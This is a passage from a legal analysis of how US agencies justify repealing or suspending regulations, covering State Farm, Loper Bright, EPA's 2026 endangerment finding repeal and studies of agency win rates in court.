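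*Regents* gives them some support, because DACA recipients were beneficiaries of a policy, not firms that had paid to comply with one. The majority also treated the harm that challengers described to families, schools and employers as something DHS should have considered, though these groups had received nothing from DHS themselves. In *Encino*, Kennedy counted service advisors as well as dealers among those who had negotiated pay around the old policy. The wording in *Fox* is also broad. It requires an agency to explain why it is disregarding circumstances that the prior policy "engendered", and it doesn't limit whose circumstances count.

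Even-handedness also supports counting more than a firm's spending as reliance. *State Farm* requires the same standard of review whether an agency adds regulation or removes it. If only a firm's spending counted, a company could invoke the doctrine against a stricter rule, but a worker could not invoke it against a repeal that exposed her to the blade.

The main difficulty is that people can benefit from a rule without relying on it. DACA recipients had each applied to the program and then made decisions because of it. Most people protected by a safety rule have never heard of it and would have behaved the same way without it. If being safer counted as serious reliance, every repeal of a safety rule would need the fuller explanation that *Fox* requires only in certain cases.

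People protected by a rule have the best claim when they can show that they acted because of it. A worker might have taken a sawmill job over a safer one because the law required guards. A union might have given up a demand for guards in exchange for higher pay, since federal law already guaranteed them. A vocational school might have opened a woodworking course for teenagers. The repeal would make each of these choices worse, just as it would the company's choice to build the factory. Such choices are harder to document than a loan, and an agency is unlikely to find them unless it asks.

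The New York case might have tested this point, but Riders Alliance and the Sierra Club, which joined the lawsuit on the MTA's side, did not bring a reliance claim. Liman therefore considered only what the transit authorities had spent and borrowed.

Under *State Farm*, an agency that repeals a safety rule without discussing the injuries the repeal could cause has ignored an important aspect of the problem, even if no one relied on the rule. But the repeal can survive that test if the agency counts the injuries and judges them acceptable. Reliance raises the further question of how to manage the transition. An agency that takes reliance seriously would ask whether the union can reopen its contract before the guards come off, and whether the school will have time to buy different saws.

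## Choosing the ground for repeal, and whether to suspend first

An agency usually has some choice about how to justify a repeal. It can say that the facts have changed, that it now weighs the costs differently, that it misread its statute, or that a new administration has other priorities. The ground it picks determines what a court will examine, and sometimes whether a later administration can bring the rule back. The agency can also choose to repeal the rule outright, suspend it while it studies the problem, or try to skip public comment.

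### What each ground requires

| Ground | What the agency has to show | How it usually fails | Can a later administration reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | What it has learned, and why the old finding no longer holds | The record points the other way, or the agency skipped evidence it could easily get | Yes, if it deals with those facts |
| New weighing of costs | What it is giving up, and that the statute allows the trade-off | It leaves out a benefit, or the statute puts safety first | Yes, with good reasons |
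| New reading of the statute | That its reading is the best one | The court reads the statute differently | If the courts adopt the reading, only Congress can change it |
| New priorities | A lawful reason for the policy it now prefers | It offers the election as the whole reason, or hides it behind an invented one | Yes |

Repealing a rule because of new facts takes the most work, but judges are most reluctant to second-guess an agency that has done that work. Repealing it because of a new weighing of costs takes less evidence but leaves the agency more open to challenge under the wording of its statute. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, told NHTSA that it was right to look at costs but should remember that Congress meant safety to be "the pre-eminent factor". Under a law like that, an agency can't weigh money saved against injuries prevented without giving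 safety the priority Congress intended.

A legal ground works differently. Suppose the agency with the invented saw rule decides that its statute covers only machines fixed to a factory floor, and most saws are portable. It doesn't have to dispute any injury figures. But if a judge thinks the statute also covers portable saws, the repeal fails, even if the agency could have made a reasonable case that blade guards cost too much.

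Agencies often give several grounds for a decision and say that each would be enough. The D.C. Circuit will generally uphold the decision if any one of its grounds is valid, as it explained in *BDPCS v. FCC* (2003), unless a challenger shows that the agency would not have acted on that ground alone. So it makes sense to add a fallback ground, but it needs its own support, and it can raise the objections that the agency chose its main ground to avoid.

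### What an election can justify

Rehnquist, who disagreed with White about the detachable belts, ended his partial dissent in *State Farm* with a passage that agencies still cite. He observed that NHTSA's change of view seemed related to the election of a president from the other party. He wrote that one administration's officials may worry more about public resistance and uncertainty than their predecessors did, and he called an election "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its programs.

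He wrote that the agency must still stay within the bounds set by Congress, and added in a footnote that a new administration may not refuse to enforce laws it dislikes or ignore statutory standards. NHTSA could reconsider automatic restraints because Congress had never required them.

Only four justices signed this opinion, but lower courts have accepted the idea. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) decision to drop an exemption from its lead-paint rule. The court said a new president and a new head of the agency went "a long way toward explaining" the change. Dropping the exemption made the rule stricter, so the principle can support tightening a safety rule as well as loosening one.

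An election can explain why an agency reopens a question and why it now values safety or cost differently, but not why it now estimates that blade guards prevent 100 injuries instead of 400. An election also can't change what a statute means, although EPA came close to arguing that it can. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) cited Rehnquist and called the election "an independent and sufficient basis" for reassessing and revising EPA's legal interpretations, but Rehnquist was writing about costs and benefits. A few lines later, EPA wrote that the statute controls "regardless of policy preferences". If that is right, the election adds nothing to the legal argument. The passage is easier to defend as an account of why EPA looked at the law again.

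### When the stated reason is not the real one

Officials sometimes give a more technical reason than their real one. In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were US citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts found that the evidence before Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could support his decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Ross had said the question would help the Justice Department enforce the Voting Rights Act. But documents showed that he had wanted it since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it before the Justice Department did. Five justices concluded that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been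 contrived" and sent the decision back to the agency. The administration then dropped the question.

Roberts wrote in the ruling that a court may not set aside a policy just because politics influenced it or an administration's priorities prompted it, and that an agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated ones. Ross lost because he had given only one reason and the record did not fit it. Such findings are rare, because courts normally look only at the agency's own record and go beyond it only when a challenger has strong evidence of bad faith. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere.

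The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson defends the ruling in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (2021), reading it together with *Regents*, the DACA case. He argues that in both cases officials made a contested political choice and gave a reason that shifted responsibility to someone else. Ross pointed to a request from another department, and Duke pointed to the attorney general's view that DACA was illegal. By rejecting these explanations, the Court pushed officials to take responsibility for their choices, so that voters could hold them to account.

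This is an attractive account of why reasons matter even when a court would allow the policy, but in neither case did the officials return to defend the policy as their own choice. Ross gave up his question, and DHS had not ended DACA when the administration left office. A careful official might instead learn to keep the request for a convenient reason out of writing. Eidelson's argument seems strongest where an agency claims that the law leaves it no choice, because that claim ends the policy debate without the agency having to take part in it.

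### A repeal that rests on law

EPA made that claim when it repealed its greenhouse gas endangerment finding on February 12, 2026. Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards for emissions from new vehicles if, in its judgment, they contribute to air pollution that may reasonably be expected "to endanger public health or welfare". In 2009, EPA found that six greenhouse gases together endanger both, and that vehicles contribute to this pollution, with a share it put at 4.3% of annual global emissions. Every later federal greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks depended on this finding, and EPA repealed them all with it.

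In its proposal of August 2025, EPA had also disputed the science, relying on a report by five scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, responded with a report concluding that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009 (Guillén and Chemnick 2026, *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*). In January 2026 a federal court ruled that the Department of Energy had broken the law on advisory committees, including its requirements for open meetings and balanced membership.

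EPA dropped the scientific argument from the final rule. The Administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the 2009 analysis, it wrote, but it was making no new finding. It gave these grounds instead:

- **The meaning of "air pollution".** In section 202(a)(1), EPA now says, the term covers only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure.
- **How findings and standards fit together.** EPA may not find that a gas is dangerous without setting standards at the same time. It must also tie the danger to the emissions from the vehicles it is regulating, not to emissions from the whole world.
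- **Major questions.** The Supreme Court requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides an issue of vast economic and political significance. EPA says Congress gave none here.
- **Futility.** Even if EPA has the power, the standards would make so little difference to the climate that keeping them is unreasonable.

EPA based the repeal on the statute and so largely avoided contradicting the findings behind the old policy. Contradicting them would have required a fuller explanation under *Fox*. EPA also did not have to say why the National Academies were wrong. When commenters argued that the Clean Air Act is a precautionary law and that doubts about the science can't justify repeal, EPA replied that it was no longer relying on such doubts. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* suggests that EPA probably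 thought any reliance on its scientific claims would be vulnerable in court.

EPA also listed the positions it had taken since 2009, in rules and court briefs, and said it now rejected them. A challenger would therefore have trouble arguing that the agency was unaware it was reversing itself.

### What Loper Bright changed

Basing a repeal on a legal ground became riskier in 2024. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine in that case, so judges must now use their "independent judgment" to find "the single, best meaning" of a statute.

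Before 2024, EPA could have argued that the Clean Air Act was ambiguous and that its new reading was reasonable, even if a judge preferred the old one. Now it has to persuade the judge that its reading is right. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) gives early figures that suggest this has made it harder for the government to win. The government has been winning about 50% of disputes over what a statute means, compared with about 70% under *Chevron*.

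Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly one the agency adopted around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept since. EPA can't easily claim that consistency because it defended the opposite reading for sixteen years. It answers that its practice before 2009 supports its current reading, and quotes a 2008 notice in which it described the Clean Air Act as a law to control regional pollutants.

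If an agency bases its decision on a mistake about the law, a court also can't uphold that decision for good policy reasons that the agency never adopted. The Supreme Court applied this rule to the Securities and Exchange Commission in *Chenery*.

But if EPA wins on this ground, its repeal will be harder to undo than if it had won on any other. A new administration can revisit facts and costs, but not a reading of the statute that the Supreme Court has adopted as the best one. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, think EPA intends this, since a victory would stop later administrations from regulating these emissions under section 202(a) until Congress changed the law.

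### The main objections, and EPA's answers

The biggest obstacle is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). In 2003 EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, arguing, much as it does now, that the Clean Air Act was not about global climate change. The Supreme Court held that the gases are "air pollutants" and that EPA "has the statutory authority to regulate" their emission from new vehicles. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) answers that the case was about the definition of "air pollutant", which applies to the whole Act, and that the Court did not require EPA to find any danger. EPA's new argument is about a different phrase, "air pollution".

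This distinction is thin. As Kranz and colleagues point out, the justices told EPA to decide whether greenhouse gases contribute "to climate change", which treats climate change as the air pollution. They also called the definition "unambiguous" and did not rely on *Chevron*, so *Loper Bright* doesn't undermine the ruling. The D.C. Circuit has to follow the ruling, but the Supreme Court could narrow or overrule it, and none of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court.

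The same case counts against EPA's claim that it must consider standards and their effects together with the danger, because the Court described the endangerment question as a "scientific judgment". In 2012 the D.C. Circuit said that under section 202(a)(1) EPA decides only whether the pollution is dangerous and whether vehicles contribute to it. EPA relies on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), where the Supreme Court required it to consider cost before regulating power plants. But in that case Congress had told EPA to regulate if it was "appropriate and necessary", which is much looser wording than section 202(a)(1).

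The major questions argument is stronger. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has twice stopped EPA from stretching the Clean Air Act to deal with greenhouse gases, in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) and *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). EPA says its 2024 vehicle standards would have forced a shift from gasoline to electric cars, much as the plan in *West Virginia* would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. Kranz and colleagues reply that the standards did not require any such shift, that *West Virginia* was about how EPA regulates, not whether it may, and that in 2014 the Court had called greenhouse gas standards for vehicles a "modest step".

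Even if EPA is right that a standard pushes carmakers too hard toward electric cars, *State Farm* suggests that this is a reason to repeal that standard, but not obviously the milder ones of 2010 or the finding itself. To repeal everything, EPA needs its broader claim that any federal response to climate change is a major question, and that claim is harder to reconcile with *Massachusetts*.

Of the rule's arguments, the futility argument looks most like an ordinary policy reason. EPA estimated that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would reduce warming by about 0.037°C and sea-level rise by about 1.4 centimeters by 2100. It halved the temperature figure, to about 0.019°C, to represent the effect of its 2024 standards. For comparison, it noted that measured global temperatures varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025.

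The comparison shows that the effect would be hard to detect, but it doesn't show that the effect is worthless. EPA used to put a dollar value on each ton of emissions avoided, which can give a large total even when the temperature change is tiny. In 2007 the Supreme Court also rejected the idea that a small step is useless because it is small, though it was discussing whether Massachusetts could sue.

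EPA's futility argument depends on a judgment about evidence, so it brings back some of the difficulty the agency had avoided by dropping the science. In 2009 EPA found that a 4.3% share was enough to count as a contribution, because every source of a global problem has to do its part. It now finds the effect too small to matter, and it admits this change too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* says that EPA's statutory arguments are disputes about climate science in disguise. That seems overstated for the argument about the meaning of "air pollution", but fairer for the one about futility.

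EPA also justifies this ground by the "enormous costs" of the standards. It advertised savings of $1.3 trillion from the repeal, but Guillén and Chemnick found a table in the same analysis showing almost $1.5 trillion in costs, mostly for fuel, repairs and insurance, without counting any harm to the climate or to health. With lower fuel prices, the repeal would instead save a net $250 billion. EPA says it did not rely on this analysis for any of its grounds. A court may accept that for the legal arguments, but an agency that calls a rule too expensive for what it achieves invites questions about its figures.

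### Where the lawsuit stands

Seventeen health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit on February 18, 2026, the day EPA published it. Eighteen young people, an electric-vehicle trade group and 24 states followed. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states asked to join on EPA's side. The repeal took effect on April 20.

Much of the argument since then has been about procedure. EPA's climate modeling for the futility ground came after the comment period closed, so the public could not criticize it. The states and the groups petitioned EPA in April to reconsider the repeal on that basis, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) reports that the health and environmental groups also call the futility claim unsupported.

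The court has moved slowly. On April 22 it said it would ask for a briefing timetable only after it had dealt with preliminary motions, according to an order quoted in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* by Menton (2026), a blogger who supports the repeal. The Climate Litigation Database's docket for *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) lists a motion to put the repeal on hold and a July 29 request to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA could answer the petitions. EPA opposed both. In mid-August the court still had not set a date for briefs on the merits, so a merits decision in 2026 is almost impossible. According to Jenner & Block's *EPA Endangerment Finding Repeal Upends Federal Climate Regulation*, the litigation could take two years or more.

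The delay matters more than usual because of the ground EPA chose. Menton worries that a new administration could take office in January 2029, before the Supreme Court has ruled, and reverse the repeal. EPA would then have lost its chance to settle the question permanently. The challengers also have reasons to hurry, because the old standards are gone while the case is pending, but some of them have asked for the pauses.

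### Suspending a rule first

An agency that doubts a rule but can't yet justify repealing it might suspend it. *State Farm* gives some support for this in two footnotes. In footnote 15, the Court responded to the Department of Transportation's argument that withdrawing the rule was a reasonable way to save car makers from spending money on belts that might not work. The Court said the department could have suspended or delayed the rule while it studied an airbag requirement.

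In August 1982, after ruling against NHTSA, the D.C. Circuit postponed the compliance date to September 1983. The two sides disagreed about whether the court had ordered the rule to take effect on that date. The Supreme Court said in footnote 21 that it did not need to decide, because the agency "had sufficient justification to suspend, although not to rescind" the standard while it reconsidered. The insurers won their case, but car makers still did not have to install automatic restraints. NHTSA had already told the D.C. Circuit that car makers could not practicably comply before September 1985.

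It makes sense to require less justification for suspending a rule than for repealing it, because the rule stays on the books and the agency claims only that it has a serious question and needs time to answer it. But the people the rule protects are just as exposed during a suspension as after a repeal, and an agency could use repeated delays to get rid of a rule it can't justify repealing. Lower courts have therefore scrutinized suspensions closely. In *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017), the D.C. Circuit rejected a 90-day stay of a methane rule and said that an agency needs statutory authority to suspend a final rule.

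*Air Alliance Houston v. EPA* (2018) shows how a longer delay can fail. In April 2013 an explosion at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people, including 12 emergency responders. In January 2017 EPA issued a rule meant to prevent chemical accidents and help local responders prepare for them. The new administration postponed the rule three times. The last time, EPA took comments first, then delayed the rule for 20 months so that it could reconsider it.

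The D.C. Circuit vacated the 20-month delay. The Clean Air Act allows EPA to stay a rule for up to three months during reconsideration, and the court held that EPA could not avoid this limit by issuing the delay as a separate rule. The court also found EPA's explanation arbitrary, because EPA had chosen the original dates after public comment and wanting to reconsider a rule is not by itself a reason to postpone it.

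EPA did have one new fact. Federal investigators had concluded in May 2016 that someone started the West fire on purpose, and EPA said this raised doubts about a rule on accidents. The judges replied that this was a weak reason to delay measures that would keep emergency responders safe and informed, given that responders had died in the explosion. EPA repeated the airbag mistake on a smaller scale by treating a doubt about one part of the rule as a reason to suspend more than that part.

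The case is consistent with the footnotes in *State Farm*. NHTSA specifically doubted whether people would use detachable belts, and the Court was content to let it suspend the standard while it studied that question. In 2017 EPA faced a statutory time limit and gave little reason for delaying the whole rule. Judges are still pressing EPA on such delays. At a hearing in October 2026, they seemed unsure that it had acted properly in giving oil and gas companies more time to start cutting methane, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*.

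An agency that wants to suspend a rule should therefore identify a statute that authorizes the suspension, suspend only the parts it doubts, and set an end date based on how long its planned work will take. The saw agency might suspend the guard requirement for a year while it tests guards in twenty sawmills, and keep its training requirement in force. If it has no test in mind, a court may reasonably suspect that delay is its actual goal.

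Some officials have tried to avoid the work of repealing a rule by asking a court to cancel it. The administration did this with a 2024 soot rule that companies and Republican-led states were already challenging. Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reports that the D.C. Circuit refused in June 2026 and upheld the rule. EPA can still repeal the rule, but it will have to give its own reasons.

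### Repealing a rule without comment

An agency that repeals a rule on legal grounds may also be tempted to skip notice and comment. In a memorandum signed on April 9, 2025, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, President Trump told agencies to check their rules against ten recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *West Virginia*. He told them to repeal unlawful rules without taking comments wherever the good-cause exception allowed it. He argued that comments are unnecessary when the law requires the repeal, and that keeping an unlawful rule in force is contrary to the public interest.

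In October 2025 the White House office that reviews regulations encouraged agencies to rely on legal arguments instead of cost-benefit analysis, as Dobkin and colleagues describe. It promised to review repeals of "facially unlawful" rules within 14 days, instead of the usual limit of 120. Susan Dudley, who used to run the office, was concerned that this would make the analysis less rigorous.

The courts have not settled whether the president's theory works, so older cases are the best guide, and most of them are discouraging. Judges read the good-cause exception narrowly and keep it mainly for emergencies and for trivial changes that nobody would want to comment on. In *Consumer Energy Council v. FERC* (1982), the D.C. Circuit considered a gas-pricing rule that FERC had revoked without taking public comment after the House of Representatives vetoed it. The court held that the veto was unconstitutional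 and that FERC should have taken comments on whether the repeal was wise.

The theory is most plausible when the Supreme Court has struck down the same rule, or one identical in every way that matters, because no comment could then save the rule. The theory is much weaker when an agency has to extend a decision about one statute to another. *Loper Bright* governs how judges read statutes and doesn't make any particular safety rule unlawful. Commenters would want to argue about whether a given rule fits its statute.

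An agency might repeal the rule at once and take comments afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted something similar in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), where agencies had issued temporary rules, asked for comments and then issued final ones. The Court upheld the final rules because the temporary ones had given the public all the notice the Administrative Procedure Act requires. But that ruling doesn't make the immediate repeal lawful if the agency had no good cause for it, and a court could restore the old rule until the final repeal is ready.

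EPA took comments on the endangerment repeal even though its main argument was that the law left it no choice. The comments exposed the weakness of the Department of Energy report in time for EPA to drop it. Without them, EPA might now be defending that report in court. The clearest procedural problem in the final rule is that EPA did not put the climate modeling out for comment.

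## What court defeats change in practice

An agency that loses a case over its explanation can usually write a better one and make the same decision again, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did in *Chenery*. If every agency did so, the duty to explain would cause delay and longer documents but rarely change outcomes. In practice the results vary. NHTSA restored the rule it had repealed, and DACA outlasted the administration that first tried to end it, but studies of more ordinary cases suggest that losing agencies still get much of what they wanted.

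### What a court does with a faulty repeal

A defeat sets the agency back least if the court remands the repeal without vacating it. The D.C. Circuit decides whether to vacate by considering how serious the fault is, including whether the agency can probably fix it, and how much disruption vacating would cause (*Allied-Signal v. NRC*, 1993).

For a repeal, the second question can favor an agency because lawsuits take time. Suppose a court rules against the repeal of the invented saw rule after three years. By then many sawmills have scrapped their blade guards, and restoring the rule immediately would put them all in violation. The agency can cite this disruption in its favor even though its own faulty repeal caused it. A court could partly solve the problem by vacating the repeal but giving sawmills some months to refit their saws.

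Agencies' apparent win rate also depends on how one counts remands without vacatur. Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto found in *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts* that only 36% of EPA's challenged major rules survived in full. The figure rises to just over 62% if mixed results that led only to a remand without vacatur count as wins.

An agency can also argue that its mistake made no difference. The FDA made this argument in the e-cigarette case, where it had not read the marketing plans it had called "critical". It said the error was harmless because it had read other companies' plans, found them materially the same, and rejected those companies too. The Fifth Circuit refused to consider this because, in its view, an error is harmless only if the law would have required the agency to reach the same result anyway.

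The Supreme Court held that this test was too strict, since a remand can also be pointless when only one of many findings is unsound. But the justices suggested that the FDA's version might be too generous to agencies. They sent the question back to the Fifth Circuit without choosing a test.

An agency repealing a safety rule will probably find this argument harder to make than the FDA did. The FDA had decided many similar applications and could point to what happened in the others. A repeal is normally a single decision, so the agency has no comparable decisions to show what it would have done without the mistake. A court might safely ignore a miscount of the sawmills in one state. But if the agency never considered an alternative or people's reliance on the rule, the court would have to guess how the agency would have weighed them, and *Chenery* bars judges from making that kind of judgment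 for an agency.

### The airbag rule after State Farm

The Transportation Department reconsidered after it lost, and in July 1984 Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new standard. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* describes it as essentially the requirement that the Transportation Department had repealed in 1981. Car makers again had to install automatic protection and could choose between airbags and automatic belts, including detachable ones.

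Dole served under the president whose administration had repealed the rule, so an election doesn't explain the reversal. Car makers had urged her to repeal the standard again, but she refused, citing the Supreme Court's reminder that Congress had made safety the most important factor. This is good evidence that the duty to explain can change a decision and not just the written explanation for it.

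Dole considered the airbags-only rule that NHTSA had ignored and rejected it, for reasons that the agency could have given in 1981:

- She estimated that an airbag would add $320 to the price of a car and $44 in fuel costs, and that replacing one after a crash would cost $800.
- Airbags did little in rollovers and rear-end crashes, and might not work well for small children sitting out of position.
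- Some people feared the chemicals that inflate airbags, or worried that a bag might go off by accident. She thought these fears would fade faster if buyers could choose a car with belts instead.
- Requiring one device might discourage makers from inventing a better one.

She also expected some owners to cut non-detachable belts, and noted that requiring such belts would in effect eliminate the middle front seat.

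New York challenged the new standard because it wanted a stricter one. In *State Farm v. Dole* (1986), the D.C. Circuit upheld Dole's decision not to require airbags because the department had now explained it. The court found that she had analyzed airbags "in considerable detail". Some parties had submitted lower cost estimates than hers, but the court left that dispute to the department.

The standard also provided that the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the country's population passed laws requiring seatbelt use by April 1989, and those laws met certain criteria. Insurers and others challenged this clause, but the D.C. Circuit said it was too early to rule on it because too few states had passed suitable laws. The requirement never lapsed. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in a later case about a car without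 airbags, the main features of the standard were unchanged five years after Dole issued it.

The insurers' win in court did not recover the time lost to the repeal. Under the schedule in force when NHTSA repealed the old standard, every new car would have had automatic protection by September 1983. Dole's version required it in 10% of new cars from September 1986 and in all of them three years later. During the phase-in, a car that protected its driver with something other than an automatic belt counted as one and a half cars toward its maker's quota, which gave makers an incentive to try airbags.

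Congress settled the matter in 1991 with a law requiring airbags for both front seats in all new cars from the 1998 model year, and in light trucks a year later. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1987 and 2017. Early airbags also killed some children in crashes they would otherwise have survived, so the concern about children was justified.

It is hard to say how many of those lives the court case saved. It didn't produce an airbag mandate, and carmakers might have adopted airbags anyway as buyers began to want them. But the case kept a requirement in force while carmakers and drivers gained experience with the technology, which probably made it easier for Congress to act.

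Dole's explanation also helped car makers defend themselves against people who sued over injuries in cars without airbags, which the insurers can't have wanted. The Justice Department argued that such suits would undermine her policy of encouraging a mixture of devices. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four and barred a claim over a 1987 Honda. The majority relied heavily on the reasons Dole had published in 1984, so an explanation that an agency writes carefully to survive one lawsuit may also decide later ones.

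### What followed the other cases

In 2009, the Supreme Court accepted the FCC's explanation for punishing single swearwords but did not consider whether the policy was constitutional. The FCC lost when the dispute returned to the Court in 2012. The justices set aside the findings against Fox and a fine of about $1.24 million on ABC and its affiliates for a scene of brief nudity. The broadcasts came before the FCC announced its new policy, so the networks had no fair notice that the agency would treat such moments as indecent. The justices left the policy in place and did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment.

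Even a good explanation for a new policy doesn't allow an agency to apply it to what people did under the old one. This limit matters more when an agency restores a rule than when it repeals one, because a repeal normally frees people from a duty. The agency can restore the duty, but it can't punish a sawmill for having removed its guards while the repeal was in force.

The car dealers in *Encino* also returned to the Supreme Court. The Ninth Circuit had reconsidered the overtime exemption, this time without deferring to the Department of Labor's badly explained rule, and again sided with the service advisors. In 2018 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 5–4. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that a service advisor is "obviously" a salesman and is engaged in servicing cars, so dealers don't owe service advisors overtime. Justice Kennedy, who had written the 2016 opinion, joined him.

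The meaning of the statute ultimately decided the case. A better explanation might have earned the department's rule some deference in 2016, but it could hardly have persuaded five justices who found the text this clear. The department's failure to explain itself mostly meant that the courts interpreted the statute without deferring to the department's reading.

In July 2020, a month after *Regents*, acting DHS secretary Chad Wolf issued a memorandum refusing new DACA applications and cutting renewals from two years to one while the department decided what to do with the program. In November a federal judge in New York found that Wolf was not lawfully in office, and in December the judge ordered DHS to reopen the program. The new administration that took office in January 2021 kept it.

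The program's opponents then used the same Act against it. In July 2021 a federal judge in Texas ruled that DHS should have used notice and comment to create DACA in 2012, and that the program would have been unlawful even if it had. DHS addressed the first objection by taking comments and issuing the program as a formal rule in August 2022, but this could not resolve the second. In January 2025 the Fifth Circuit held that DHS had no power to give recipients work permits and other benefits, but it left their protection from deportation in place. It limited its order to Texas and let existing recipients keep renewing while the case returned to the trial judge. About half a million people still had DACA at the time.

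The Fifth Circuit made the split that Roberts, in *Regents*, had faulted DHS for not considering, but it remained difficult to work out what the split means for recipients in Texas.

The 2020 ruling gave the recipients years of work and legal protection, but no lasting right to either. Kavanaugh had predicted that the ruling would only cause delay. He was right about the law, but he underrated how much delay can matter when an election is five months away.

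### How often agencies lose

Famous cases are a poor guide to how agencies ordinarily fare in court. The fullest count of one administration's record, *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021), covers 278 challenges to agency policies of the first Trump administration that ended in a ruling or in the agency backing down. The administration won 65 of them, or 23%. Earlier studies of other administrations had found that agencies win about 70%. Davis Noll was litigation director at the Institute for Policy Integrity, a New York University research group that had filed briefs in several of the cases.

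Her choices about what to count have a small effect on the win rate. She counted it as a loss when an agency withdrew a policy after someone sued, which earlier studies did not do. Without those cases the win rate is 26%. She left out cases that a court dismissed without deciding whether the agency had obeyed the law, for example because the challenger had sued in the wrong court. She also excluded independent agencies, executive orders and minor decisions about single projects. The Institute for Policy Integrity's *Roundup* combined rulings from different courts on the same policy and adjusted for later reversals. It counted 57 wins and 188 losses, which is again 23%.

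The administration did worse in deregulation cases, winning 13 of 79, and it won only 6% of cases about delaying a rule. Davis Noll counted 78 losses due at least partly to a poor explanation, about 42% of the cases that a court decided against the government. Problems with the statute were more common, appearing in 117. Just over a quarter of the losses due to poor explanation involved a failure to deal properly with costs and benefits. Many of the rules the administration wanted to repeal had come with an analysis showing that they did more good than harm, and agencies tended to count the savings from repeal but leave out the benefits the public would lose.

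EPA's rule on wood-burning heaters illustrates the difficulty. When EPA adopted the rule, it estimated net benefits of $3 billion to $7 billion, largely from fewer early deaths and asthma cases. It later made two proposals to delay parts of the rule but finalized neither. Davis Noll thinks the agency could not find a way to justify the harm from a delay. If she is right, the duty to explain stopped the delay without a court ruling, so a count of court wins and losses would miss this effect.

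Counts for the second Trump administration are higher than 23%, but they measure different things:

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Law360, January 2026 | More than 400 lawsuits in the first year | The government lost nearly twice as often as it won |
| Above the Law, March 2026 | Cases at each level of the courts | The government won 41% in district courts, 45% in appeals courts and 84% in the Supreme Court |
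| Just Security, November 2026 | Cases with a ruling, out of 1,000 filed | Challengers won some relief in 66% |

The first row comes from *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* (Bayles, 2026). The second comes from *How Trump's True Believer Judges Are Warping the Federal Courts* (Above the Law, 2026), which attributes the Supreme Court figure largely to emergency orders. For the third, *Milestone Crossed* (Goodman, 2026) announced the thousandth case, and *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the share. That share includes temporary orders, which a higher court may lift within weeks.

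These tallies cover many kinds of disputes, most of which have little to do with repealing rules. The most relevant is Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025), which by its March 2026 update listed 91 cases in which judges had found government action arbitrary and capricious since January 2025. The list shows that courts still enforce the requirement often, but it includes only government defeats, so it doesn't show what share of challenges succeed.

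### What win rates can't show

People mostly challenge the decisions they think they can defeat. Suppose agencies repeal 100 rules, explaining 80 of the repeals well and 20 badly. Challengers sue over 18 of the badly explained repeals and 7 of the well-explained ones, and win 15 of the 25 cases. The agencies win only 40% of the cases, but 85 of their 100 repeals stand.

To get around this, Dimenstein and colleagues started with all 1,870 major rules that agencies issued from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration. Challengers had sued over only 397 of them. Courts had ruled on 320 of those, and 49% survived completely. The other 160 or so, about 9% of all the major rules, lost at least in part.

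By their count, the first Trump administration won outright on 31% of its challenged major rules, against 63% for the Clinton administration. That gap is still large, but smaller than the one between 23% and 70%. The larger gap seems to come partly from comparing important and disputed policies with a more ordinary mixture of cases.

Selection can also raise agencies' win rate, because their lawyers warn them about weak explanations and they may drop a repeal before anyone can sue. If agencies and challengers could both predict court decisions perfectly, they would hardly ever need a ruling. A high win rate might therefore mean that judges are lenient or that agencies are careful, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

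Early tallies are especially misleading. Partway through the first Trump administration, Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court* reported that the administration had won one of 19 cases, or 5%. This rate was low because hasty delays of existing rules, which were the easiest actions to defeat, had reached the courts first.

### What agencies do after a remand

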